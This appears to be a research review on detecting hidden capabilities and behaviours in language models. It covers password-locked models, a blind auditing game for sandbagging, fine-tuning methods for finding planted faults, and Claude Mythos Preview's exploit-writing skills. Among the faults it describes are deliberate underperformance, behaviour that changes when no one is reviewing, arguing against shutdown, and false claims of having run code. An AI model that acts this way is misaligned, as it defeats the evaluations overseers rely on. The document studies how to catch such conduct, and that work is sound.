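Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced password-locked models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. These models do a task well if the prompt contains a password and badly if it does not. The researchers wanted to find out when fine-tuning, which is further training on a fairly small set of examples, brings out a skill that ordinary prompts miss. They built the models because they knew of too few natural cases for a systematic study.

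Under one definition, a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt makes it do the task well. A prompt is reasonable if it does not itself supply the skill. For example, an evaluator testing whether a model can translate French words may tell it to act as a professional translator but may not paste in a French–English dictionary. The capability is hidden from anyone who does not know a prompt that works. Researchers who build a password-locked model already know such a prompt.

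They made such a model in four steps:

1. They fine-tuned a large model to do the task as well as possible. Its way of answering is $\pi^{\text{strong}}$.
2. They trained a much smaller model to imitate those answers. It attempts every problem but often gets it wrong. Its way of answering is $\pi^{\text{weak}}$.
3. They collected problems $x$ and gave the plain problems weak answers and the problems with a password strong answers.
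4. They trained a fresh copy of the large model on both sets together.

The training data are therefore

$$D_{\text{lock}} = \{(x, y) : y \sim \pi^{\text{weak}}(x)\} \;\cup\; \{(\text{pwd}+x+\text{pwd},\, y) : y \sim \pi^{\text{strong}}(x)\}$$

For programming problems, a model with seven billion parameters learned to imitate one with one billion. Without the password, it made the kind of mistakes a weak model makes.

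Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to restore the skill without the password. They used four tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and explaining bugs in a program. For tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the lost performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a model can learn less from a single letter than from a full solution. Fine-tuning on one kind of problem usually restored performance on other kinds too, even when each had its own password.

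Fine-tuning worked less well without good demonstrations. When trained on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often gets the answer wrong, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often remained well below their performance with the password, and more demonstrations did not close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens a published evaluation of Claude 3, in which Anthropic looked for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Fine-tuning also left a large gap when the task was to explain faulty programs, even with good reference explanations, probably because the locked model could not imitate them closely.

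An evaluator who cannot demonstrate a task may still be able to recognise a correct answer. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this case with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its successes. In one version, the locked model attempted 640 problems, the researchers trained it on the 64 best answers, and they repeated this cycle 50 times. This recovered most of the skill at writing and criticising code. It worked worse for mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a one-billion-parameter model so poor at mathematics that the imitation rarely produced a correct solution to reward. When they locked a model to produce random text, reinforcement learning did not recover the skill at all.

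That failure matters most for dangerous capabilities, because if a model is better than any person at some task, nobody can write the demonstrations that work so well in these experiments.

The successes may also be partly due to a weak lock. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on the weak model's own answers, which contain no better solutions than the locked model already gave, performance still rose slightly on two of the four tasks. On those tasks, part of the recovery may come from disturbing the lock rather than from the content of the demonstrations. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, argue more generally that when a test model's secrets are easy to extract, success shows that the test model is weak, not that the method is strong. Researchers have since built stronger locks. *Eliciting sandbagged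 LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes one that adds a second round of training, called circuit breaking, so that withholding the password changes the model's internal representations as well as its answers.

### An auditing game for sandbagging

Greenblatt and colleagues knew that every model they tried to unlock had a hidden skill. An auditor examining a new model does not know whether it has one, and has to avoid mistaking a weak model for a locked one.

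In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues tested auditors under those conditions. Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability on a test. It matters because developers use capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues had also studied how to recover password-locked skills, but researchers had paid less attention to telling sandbagging models from harmless ones.

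The team, mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, split into two sides. A red team prepared five models and chose the tests. Two of the models sandbagged, and each had to score at least ten percentage points higher on some test when given its password. The other three were benign, though the red team could give them odd habits that might look suspicious. A blue team then had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tests. It had 160 person-hours to investigate without training the models, then another 80 in which training was allowed. It could compare each model with a small reference model that it knew to be honest.

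| Model | What the red team had done | Blue team's suspicion, no training | Suspicion, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cedar** | Made a 70-billion-parameter model imitate an 8-billion one on almost everything | 25% | 96% |
| **Oak** | Made a model fail at hacking exercises only, and overuse double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| **Baobab** | Benign, but overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| **Maple** | Benign, but sometimes switches language while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
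| **Yew** | Benign: a copy of the reference model with extra layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

The blue team won a point only if it gave a sandbagging model at least a 90 percent probability of sandbagging, or a benign model at most 50 percent. By this standard, it classified one of five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second, fewer than coin tosses would get right on average. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its suspicions to meet these thresholds. Still, it named Cedar as the only model fit for deployment.

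In the first phase, the auditors mainly read transcripts and tried different prompts. The transcripts did not expose Cedar, because its wrong answers were the ones a genuinely weak model would give. Asked to count the musical instruments in a list, it named each kind, skipped the chairs and got the total wrong, much as the 8-billion-parameter model did. Yew was the reference model itself, but auditors who expected a more capable model found its habit of repeating failed commands suspicious.

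Prompting did no better. The team tried sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to do badly, reasoning that a large jump in score would reveal a locked skill. But benign models often improved as much as Cedar, and different models responded to different prompts.

A third method did pick out Cedar. The team asked each model to play an honest or a dishonest character and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to distinguish the two. The probe's deception scores were higher for Cedar on many tests. The team did not rely on these scores, partly because the same kind of probe also reacted to the double negatives in Baobab and Oak, as the red team had intended.

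In the second phase, the blue team fine-tuned models on a single worked solution from a stronger model. Cedar's scores on several tests jumped by amounts that matched its underperformance. The team ran out of time to do the same for hacking exercises. When Taylor and colleagues tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 points, which they believe would have convinced the blue team.

However, Oak's password raises its score by only 13 points, so most of the 35-point gain must have come from something other than removing the lock. Benign models also improved. Baobab gained ten points on a set of difficult science questions, so the team continued to suspect it. Noughts and crosses is the clearest case of this confusion, because the computer opponent always made the same moves and a model that had seen one winning game could repeat it. A rise in score after training may mean that the model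 already had the skill, or that the demonstration taught it what it needed.

The demonstration also has to come from the right task. Fine-tuning Cedar on one test usually improved its results on others, because Cedar underperformed on nearly all of them. That approach failed on Oak, which had only one narrow weakness. Training the models not to refuse requests improved neither model.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that, in the short term, developers fine-tune a model on the tasks in a test before judging its abilities, whether or not they suspect sandbagging. Like model hardening for classifiers, this avoids the detection problem. It is a sound way to estimate how dangerous a model could be on a known task, but it does not show whether the original model was sandbagging, and it can overstate what the model would do without the extra training.

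### Behaviours hidden from an auditor

A model may also hide a tendency rather than a skill. Almost any language model can flatter a user, for example, so proving that a model can flatter doesn't help an auditor find out whether it does so under unusual circumstances.

Marks and colleagues (2025) planted such a tendency in an earlier blind audit. Red teams trained models to pursue a hidden objective, and blue teams with different kinds of access tried to identify it. Lamerton and Roger (2026) report in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that methods based on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into separate features, could recover the objective, while direct questioning never worked under realistic conditions. Unlike the red teams in Taylor and colleagues' game, these red teams did not craft harmless models to mislead the auditors. In their own experiments,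 Lamerton and Roger found that auditors who could only converse with a model usually missed a planted loyalty, even when they knew whom it favoured.

Questioning a model will not reveal a hidden behaviour if the auditor never creates the conditions that trigger it. Trigger inversion searches for the trigger itself. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) try to do without the trigger. They measure how little training it takes to make a behaviour appear in ordinary conversation.

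Their procedure has five steps:

1. The auditor picks a behaviour to look for and collects a few hundred examples of an assistant blatantly displaying it. The examples do not contain the trigger.
2. The auditor fine-tunes the model on these examples but lets only a random fraction $p$ of the trainable weights change. (In the larger models, the trainable weights are those of a small add-on called a LoRA adapter.)
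3. Training usually lasts 100 steps. At regular intervals, the model answers new prompts, and a second language model scores how strongly the answers show the behaviour.
4. The auditor repeats this for several values of $p$, including 100 percent.
5. The auditor runs the same test on controls. These can be other models that are thought not to have the behaviour, or other behaviours that the suspect model is thought not to have.

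Some behaviours are harder to learn than others for any model, so the procedure compares each result with what full training achieves. If $e(M_{t,p}, D)$ is the score of model $M$ after $t$ steps on examples $D$, the quantity of interest is

$$R = \frac{e(M_{t,p}, D)}{e(M_{t,1}, D)}$$

A value near 1 means that changing a small share of the weights did nearly as much as changing all of them. Kane and colleagues expect higher values for a behaviour the model already has, because training then only has to make it more common. The choice of $p$ matters a great deal, because models learn the behaviour whether or not they had it before if all the weights can change, and none learn anything if too few can.

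The first test used five versions of an eight-billion-parameter model. Each had one planted fault, such as endorsing bad arguments, leaving out obvious safety warnings, or arguing against plans to shut down an AI system. The fault appeared only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. Each version had a control model trained on the same prompts but always with good answers.

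Ten standard attempts to elicit the planted faults, with 100 answers per attempt, could not distinguish the models that had them from the controls, but limited-parameter fine-tuning could. With 5 percent of the weights free to change, every model with a planted fault learned to show it widely before its control did. For most faults, the gap was widest when 3 to 10 percent of the weights could change.

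An auditor will rarely have such a well-matched control. Kane and colleagues therefore also compared the five models with one another, training each on all five faults. Four of them picked up their own fault much more readily than the other models did. The exception was a model trained to stop partway through a list of tasks. All five models, including the one that already had this behaviour, struggled to learn it with limited training, so an auditor with only this comparison would have missed it.

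A further test used models from AuditBench, a collection that other researchers had built to challenge auditors. Those researchers had trained the models not to reveal their planted behaviours. Kane and colleagues screened thirteen models and kept the seven that clearly showed their planted behaviour when triggered. Limited-parameter fine-tuning separated all seven from Qwen3-14B, the model they came from. The separation was clearest when 10 to 20 percent of the adapter's weights could change.

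The training examples did not have to match the planted behaviour exactly. One AuditBench model invents references when someone asks for sources on AI safety. The auditors trained it on a related mistake, adding a wrong author to a paper even though the prompt had given the real authors. This makes the method more useful because an auditor may have only a rough idea of what to look for. Kane and colleagues do not establish how closely the examples must match the behaviour.

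The screening weakens the evidence from the seven successes out of seven. It removed six models whose behaviour was too weak or too similar to the original model's, and an auditor is presumably most likely to miss weak behaviours. Another limitation is that the control in this test was an unmodified model, so some of the difference might come from the AuditBench models having been fine-tuned at all, rather than from what they were trained to do. Fine-tuning alone is less likely to explain the results of the first experiment, because its controls had been through similar training.

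### Two behaviours that nobody planted

Kane and colleagues also tried the method on two behaviours that arose in ordinary development. Applying the same method to planted and unplanned behaviour provides the comparison the 2021 proposal needs.

Gemma3-27b-it, a model from Google, tends to write as though in emotional distress after several rounds of conversation. Two models of similar size, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, do not. Kane and colleagues trained all three on 450 distressed answers to puzzles. When only 15 to 25 percent of the adapter's weights could change, Gemma reached about the same level as with full training, while the other two fell short of their own full-training levels throughout that range.

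Kane and colleagues then trained Gemma on two habits it had no known tendency towards: replying in Greek to English questions and mentioning birds in almost every sentence. These habits required at least 25 percent of the adapter's weights. The researchers put the share needed for distress at only 5 percent here, lower than in the comparison with other models, so the order of the behaviours is easier to trust than any particular threshold.

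In the other unplanned behaviour, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claims to have run code that it had no means of running. Ordinary test prompts did not elicit these false claims, but an earlier large-scale search had found prompts that did. The same search found no prompts that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5 percent of the adapter's weights free to change, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for both lashing out and recommending hard drugs.

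These results are good evidence that a method developed on planted behaviours can also detect some unplanned ones. They are weaker evidence than a blind test would give, because Kane and colleagues already knew which behaviours to expect. The controls for Qwen are also questionable. Developers usually train models not to abuse people or promote drugs, which could make those behaviours slow to learn even if the model had some hidden tendency towards them. False claims about running code may be quicker to learn because training discourages them less. To rule this out, a researcher could take a second model that does not make such claims and train it on the same three sets of examples.

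Both behaviours are tendencies rather than skills. Kane and colleagues say they study things a model is known to be capable of but does at different rates, and Gemma already has the abilities needed to write a distressed message. Their experiments therefore connect planted tendencies with unplanned ones, but they don't show whether the method would reveal an unsuspected ability, such as designing toxins.

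### The dispute over planted test cases

Hendrycks returned to the subject in *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, a 2022 post for readers concerned with existential risk. One criticism of trojan research listed in the post is that "real hidden behavior might be hidden very differently from human-created Trojans", so trojan detectors might not help. Another is that most trojans at the time only changed a classifier's answer, while real hidden behaviour could be more complex. The post presents these as objections people raise, which its authors do not necessarily accept.

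Language models with planted behaviours have largely resolved the concern that test trojans are too simple. Imitating a weaker model across a range of tests is far more complex than labelling a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The concern about how the behaviour is hidden remains.

A search method that works on planted behaviours may miss unplanned ones because of how researchers plant behaviours. A model normally acquires its skills during a long and varied training run, whereas a planted behaviour usually comes from brief training at the end on a narrow set of examples. Minder and colleagues reported in 2025 that such narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in a model's activations. A detector could therefore score well by picking up signs of recent fine-tuning, and it would find nothing in a model whose behaviour came from ordinary training. Taylor and colleagues guarded against this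 in their game by also fine-tuning benign models to have odd habits.

Another remedy is to make the planting more like ordinary training, for example by mixing the planted examples into a larger and more varied set. Greenblatt and colleagues tested an extreme version, building the lock in from the start of training. They trained small models, with 18 million parameters, to apply a sequence of simple functions to four numbers. A locked model skipped half of the 32 functions unless given a password. Some models learned the functions first and were locked afterwards, while others trained on locked data from the start.

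Models locked from the start took two to four times as much data to unlock, but all of them unlocked, and the number of demonstrations was still small. Planting a behaviour late makes it easier to bring out, so results on fine-tuned test models are probably too optimistic. But the difference was only in how much data was needed, at least in a model this small.

Greenblatt and colleagues give three further reasons why a natural hidden skill might be harder to recover than a locked one:

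- A password is a simple condition, while a natural skill may depend on its context in complicated ways.
- A locked model has learned to imitate an attempt at the task, which gives reinforcement learning something to reward. A model with a natural hidden skill may never make a useful attempt.
- The researchers trained the strong behaviour into the model just before hiding it, so it may lie closer to the surface than a natural skill would.

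Planted behaviours can also be harder to find than natural ones. The red team in the auditing game chose Cedar's behaviour to defeat the methods it expected the blue team to use. Taylor and colleagues say that they trained their models directly to underperform, so the models did not need to reason about it in writing. If a model instead worked out a strategy for sandbagging, an auditor might be able to read that strategy in its reasoning. The 2022 post similarly suggests that real bad intentions might be easy to read in an AI system's train of thought.

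The contest also had a practice round, which shows how much detection depends on the way a behaviour is planted. The red team made only a token effort, creating its sandbagging models by instructing them to underperform and then training them on the results. The blue team identified one of the two by reading transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other after prompting it, and accused no benign model. In the main game, the sandbagging models imitated a real weaker model and the benign models had distracting habits, and the same methods failed badly. All ten models had either planted behaviours or none. If a detector's success varies this much between two ways of planting the same kind of behaviour, a developer has little basis for applying either result to a skill that nobody planted.

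A search method that fails to find planted behaviour may still find unplanned behaviour. Prompting was of little use against Cedar because the red team had worked to make it ineffective. But users of an image model that nobody had trained to resist prompting found by trial and error that the phrase "Unreal Engine" improved its pictures.

### What a score on planted behaviours measures

Planted tests measure sensitivity only to the kind of behaviour planted, and even that figure is uncertain when the tests are few. If a method has sensitivity $s$ and the test models are independent, it finds all seven of seven with probability $s^7$. To exceed 5 percent, $s$ only has to be greater than

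$$0.05^{1/7} \approx 0.65$$

A method that misses a third of such behaviours could therefore still get a perfect score like the one on AuditBench. Taylor and colleagues, who had ten models and one blue team, decline to estimate detection rates. Kane and colleagues also give no rate of misses or false alarms, and did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit.

For unplanned skills, the missing figure can change a decision. Suppose a developer thinks there is a probability $q$ that a model has some dangerous hidden skill, and runs a scan that never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the probability is

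$$P(\text{skill} \mid \text{clean scan}) = \frac{q(1-s)}{1-qs}$$

If $q$ is 20 percent and the scan's sensitivity is 90 percent, a clean scan lowers the probability to about 2 percent. If the sensitivity is 90 percent only for planted skills and 30 percent for unplanned ones, the probability after a clean scan is about 15 percent.

As with classifiers, false alarms are hard to measure because nobody can be sure that a model is clean. Taylor and colleagues required benign models to score no more than five points below their original versions, because they could not reliably confirm that a weaker model had really lost a skill.

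Planted tests are still useful for comparing methods and exposing weak ones. The blue team learned that the practice round's techniques failed in the main game, which it could not have learned by scanning an ordinary model. Results on unplanned behaviours, such as Gemma's distress, can also strengthen the evidence for a method, especially if the auditors do not know in advance what they will find.

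Even with more realistic planting, a search would still need a target, a requirement that also limits trigger inversion. The blue team needed a demonstration from the right task to catch Oak, and Kane and colleagues need examples of each behaviour they test for. A skill that nobody has thought of will have no demonstration, and if an audit misses it, the method's measured sensitivity will not reflect the miss.

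## Capabilities that developers learned of late

The evidence for unplanned capabilities consists of the examples people have found so far. It begins with three cases that Hendrycks and colleagues gave in 2021: GPT-3's arithmetic, image prompts that mention Unreal Engine, and a small network that mastered its task long after it seemed to have stopped learning. The image case is the only one of the three in which outsiders found something the developer had missed.

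### GPT-3's arithmetic

OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next word in a large body of text, much of it from the internet. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced the model, tested whether it could also calculate. The test used ten kinds of problem, such as adding two numbers below 100 or working out 6+(4×8), with 2,000 randomly generated problems of each kind. Only exactly correct answers counted.

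Smaller versions of the model did worse on the same problems. The second largest, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit addition and subtraction problems about half the time and every other kind less than 10 percent of the time. The largest, with 175 billion, solved all the two-digit additions and 80 percent of the three-digit ones.

These results come from prompts that included a few solved problems. The full model did worse on bare questions, as the scores that *a survey on GPT-3* (2022) sets side by side make plain:

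| Problem | Question alone | With solved examples |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 76.9% | 100% |
| Three-digit addition | 34.2% | 80.4% |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0% | 25.5% |
| Five-digit addition | 0.7% | 9.3% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 19.8% | 29.2% |

The skill was therefore partly latent. A tester who asked only bare questions would have measured less than half the accuracy in three-digit addition that the same weights could achieve.

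Brown and colleagues also checked whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers. They searched the training data for their three-digit problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Many wrong answers looked like failures to carry a one, which suggests that the model was calculating rather than recalling. But the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that models do arithmetic much better with numbers that are common in text, and a search for complete problems would not show how often the individual numbers appeared in the training data.

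The model's skill at arithmetic was unplanned, but its developers discovered it early enough to report it in the paper that introduced the model. They found it because somebody thought to test arithmetic. They also tested five word puzzles. Performance on these mostly improved smoothly with model size, but no version could spell a word backwards. It is hard to see how anyone could have predicted which of these skills would appear abruptly, which gradually and which not at all.

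### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a network of about 400,000 parameters to fill in tables of simple operations. One was division modulo 97, in which numbers start again at 0 after 96, like the hours on a clock. They trained the network on half of the equations and tested it on the other half.

After fewer than 1,000 training steps, the network answered the equations it had seen almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the rest. Its accuracy on the unseen equations barely improved until about step 100,000, then climbed close to perfect near step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues called this delayed learning "grokking".

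Anyone who tracked only the network's accuracy on its training equations would have seen no sign of the change, and would probably have ended the run long before it happened. Power and colleagues saw it because they had held some equations out for testing and continued the run.

The famous curve is an extreme example because the researchers chose settings that emphasised the delay. Such delays were typical only when the network had barely enough data to find the rule. With more data, accuracy on seen and unseen equations tended to rise together. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) later produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it on the original kind of task, so grokking depends on the training setup.

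Grokking is an awkward example of an unplanned capability, because the researchers wanted the network to solve these equations and only the timing was unplanned. The timing still matters to anyone who scans a model during training, because a skill may be missing from one saved copy of the weights and present in a later one even though the training error is the same. A clean scan of the earlier copy is therefore weak evidence about the later one.

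### The Unreal Engine trick

On 5 January 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained to pick the caption that best fits a picture. CLIP cannot generate images, but hobbyists worked out within a day how to use it to steer a program that can, according to *Alien Dreams*, the Machine Learning at Berkeley blog post that Hendrycks and colleagues cite. The image generator produces a picture, CLIP rates how well it fits the user's words, and a search procedure adjusts the generator's input to raise the rating.

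Around early April, two of these hobbyists paired CLIP with VQ-GAN, a generator from Heidelberg University. A user called jbustter on the chat server of the research group EleutherAI then found that adding "rendered in unreal engine" to a request made the pictures look much more realistic. Unreal Engine is software for building 3D video games, and CLIP was probably trained on many game images with that caption. By 31 May, people were calling this the "unreal engine trick", according to the Twitter user arankomatsuzaki (2021).

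The discovery came up to five months after CLIP's release, but no more than about two months after its pairing with VQ-GAN. The shorter delay is arguably the fairer measure, because the better pictures came from two models built by different organisations, and the Heidelberg researchers had posted their VQ-GAN paper less than three weeks before OpenAI released CLIP. OpenAI could have found the trick before release only by testing CLIP as part of a tool that nobody had built yet.

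In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) later made the general point that developers cannot fully anticipate how a model will behave in use, partly because users find new applications and new ways of prompting. They concluded that testing often has to continue after release.

### Sharp jumps and all-or-nothing scores

GPT-3 improved suddenly between 13 and 175 billion parameters. In 2022, Wei and colleagues generalized this pattern, arguing that many abilities are missing from small models and appear abruptly in larger ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports their definition, under which an ability is emergent if models perform at random up to a certain scale and well above random beyond it. If they are right, developers cannot use tests on small models to predict what a large one will do.

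Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers keep score. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability $p$, independently of the others. If only a completely correct answer counts, its expected score is

$$P(\text{all five digits right}) = p^5$$

| Chance of getting each digit right | Score for whole answers |
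|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% |
| 0.6 | 8% |
| 0.7 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 59% |

If a model gets each of an answer's five parts right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^5$. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3 percent to 59 percent. Raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.6 adds about 5 points to that score, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 26. On a chart of whole answers, the skill therefore seems to appear suddenly, although the model improved steadily.

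Pass/fail scoring can produce an even sharper jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of an underlying score that rises smoothly with model scale $s$, as $z_s = a\log s + b$. If a benchmark reports only whether $z_s$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the result is 0 at every scale up to $e^{(\tau-b)/a}$ and 1 above it.

When Schaeffer and colleagues replotted published results with continuous measures, most of the curves became smooth. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that Schaeffer's group still allowed for some genuine jumps.

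*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) lends some support to the formula's independence assumption, presenting evidence that language models process the digits of a sum along separate pathways. But GPT-3's scores do not fit one fixed value of $p$. It got 80 percent of three-digit sums right, which implies a $p$ of about 0.93. At that value it would have got about 70 percent of five-digit sums right, but it got only 9 percent. Each digit evidently becomes harder to get right as the numbers grow. All-or-nothing scoring may explain why progress with model size looked so sudden, but it cannot explain why long sums were so much harder than short ones.

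Some jumps also remain when researchers use continuous measures. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) tested models on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions during training. They recorded accuracy, the probability a model gave to the right answer, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in its probabilities. All three began to improve once the model's training loss (its average error in predicting text) fell below a certain level.

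*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to how Schaeffer and colleagues identified jumps. If four models of increasing size score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent, the group's measure gives an emergence score of 8.5, which equals the total rise of 85 points divided by the median step of 10. That score is below the group's threshold, yet most people would call the last step a jump.

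Lu and colleagues raise a different objection, that these abilities are not new. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their conclusion that the abilities come from memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt. GPT-3's gains from solved examples partly fit this view. But Brown and colleagues also found that the full model did significantly better without examples than any smaller version did with them, so learning from the prompt can't explain the whole difference between model sizes.

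On this evidence, all-or-nothing scoring creates many of the reported jumps, though not all of them.

### What a smooth curve leaves unknown

If a skill improves smoothly, a developer who measures it in small models can estimate how well the next model will perform, which is a good reason to use scores that give credit for partial success. But this works only for skills the developer already measures. Both sides of the dispute drew their curves from tasks for which somebody had written a test. A skill that nobody tests may improve smoothly from one model to the next and remain hidden throughout.

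Du and colleagues' result could help with forecasting, because developers already record the training loss. If earlier models acquired a skill when their loss reached a certain value, a developer can expect a new model to acquire it at about the same loss. But developers have to test for the skill to find that value, and they cannot tell from the loss alone which skills will appear at losses lower than any model has yet reached.

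Model size is a poorer guide to which models need checking. In 2020, the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 got only half of two-digit additions right. Five years later, *Modular Arithmetic* reported that models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and no special training in arithmetic got 98.5 to 100 percent of simple additions right. The tests were not identical, but a rule exempting models below a certain size from checking would have become outdated.

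Even a sound forecast may not show what a particular model can do. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models trained to do addition, whose training differed only in the random numbers used. The models fell into separate clusters instead of spreading around an average, even when scored on a continuous measure, their worst error on any part of an answer. Two runs of the same training procedure can therefore produce one model with a skill and one without it, so someone has to test the actual model.

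### The cyber skills of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, on 7 April 2026. That day, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find previously unknown security holes in every major operating system and web browser, and write exploits, which are working attacks that use those holes. They wrote that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities" and attributed them to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working autonomously.

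Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting security flaws than Anthropic's previous models. Carlini and colleagues had earlier asked Claude Opus 4.6 to turn flaws it had found in Firefox into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and partly succeeded 29 more times. Another test covered about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash a model could cause from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 reached at most grade 3, and only once. Mythos Preview reached grade 5, complete control, on ten fully patched programs. A month before, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

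Anthropic's researchers discovered all this by testing the model. They started with the benchmarks they used for earlier models, but Mythos Preview did so well that most of these could no longer measure it. A small team therefore spent several weeks looking for zero-days, which are security holes nobody has reported yet:

1. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine without internet access.
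2. They asked the model to rank the program's files by how likely each was to contain an interesting bug.
3. They started many copies of the model, each on a different file, with a prompt that amounted to a request to find a security hole.
4. Each copy read the code, ran the program to check its suspicions, and reported either no bug or a bug with steps to reproduce it.
5. A final copy judged whether each report was real and important.

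Zero-days also avoid the problem that Brown and colleagues had with memorised sums, because the model could not have read in training about a hole that nobody knew of. One hole let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and had been there for 27 years. The model found it in a series of a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000 in total. Anthropic engineers without security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

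The claim that these skills were unplanned relies on the developer's own account and on the qualifier "explicitly". Anthropic wanted a model that was good at code, and Carlini and colleagues say that the improvements that help it fix vulnerabilities also help it exploit them. Hendrycks and colleagues warned in 2021 that models fine-tuned for hacking could sharply lower the skill an attacker needs, and Shevlane and colleagues included finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities in their 2023 list of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic knew that it should measure this skill but apparently did not know how strong it would be, which made it a "known unknown", in the 2021 paper's terms, well before April 2026.

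The UK's AI Security Institute reports independent tests in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text in each expert-level exercise. No model had solved any of these exercises before April 2025, and Mythos Preview solved 73 percent. The testers also had it attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which they estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it.

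The simulation illustrates the dispute over scoring. Mythos Preview completed the attack three times and Opus 4.6 never did, so an observer who counted only completed attacks would have seen a skill appear suddenly. But Opus 4.6 already completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview. Ten attempts are also too few for a firm conclusion about completed attacks, because a model that succeeds 10 percent of the time would fail all ten in about 35 percent of such tests.

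The Institute's network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so its success there does not show that it could break into a well-protected company. It also failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system, because it got stuck in the ordinary office network before reaching that system. However, results were still improving when the testers reached their limit of 100 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt, so the scores depend partly on where the testers set that limit.

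Anthropic found the skill before it gave a limited group of outside organisations access to the model, which was early compared with the Unreal Engine trick. But its methods for measuring the skill had to catch up. On 22 May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) published a separate account of how to measure exploit writing, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. They wrote that they had been most worried by the model's ability to combine several weaknesses into a complete attack.

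### Whether a trojan detector would have helped

Trigger inversion needs a target output, and GPT-3's arithmetic had no single one because different sums have different answers. Someone could have searched for a phrase that made the answers correct more often, but they would have needed sums with known answers, and they could have tested the model on those directly.

The Unreal Engine trick is the best candidate because one phrase improved pictures of many different subjects, much as a backdoor trigger works on many different inputs. Under arankomatsuzaki's post, somebody asked why nobody had used backpropagation to find the best such phrase. Trigger inversion uses the same calculation to adjust its pattern, so the suggestion amounts to trigger inversion used to find a skill. The same person joked that all this needed was a good loss function for quality. That is the difficult part, because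 the function would have to put a number on how good a picture looks. With such a function and the right pair of models, a tool built for trojans might well have found the phrase before jbustter did.

In their study of grokking, Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of a network that had learned addition modulo a prime number. They found the numbers arranged in a ring, the natural shape for arithmetic that wraps around. This is a small example of what Hendrycks and colleagues hoped for when they proposed predicting capabilities from weights alone. But the network was tiny and had only one task, which the researchers knew before they looked.

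A trojan detector would have helped least with Mythos Preview. The model had no trigger to recover, because a plain request was enough to make it attack programs. If it attacks programs with the same abilities it uses to repair them, a detector of unusual internal mechanisms would also have found little.

In all four cases, people found the skill by giving a model something to do and checking how well it did it.

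### The number still hidden

The capabilities discovered so far are probably skewed toward skills that appear in response to an obvious request, have results that are easy to check, and matter to testers. Arithmetic and exploit writing fit that description well, since a tester can see whether a sum is right or a program crashes. An ability to wear down a particular kind of person over months of conversation would be much harder to notice. A skill that appears only with more computation than anyone has yet used would also remain undiscovered.

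For the same reason, nobody can tell from these cases how long capabilities usually stay hidden. The known delays range from zero to a few months, but they cover only capabilities that people have found. Any average of them leaves out the capabilities that are still hidden, whose delays are still growing.

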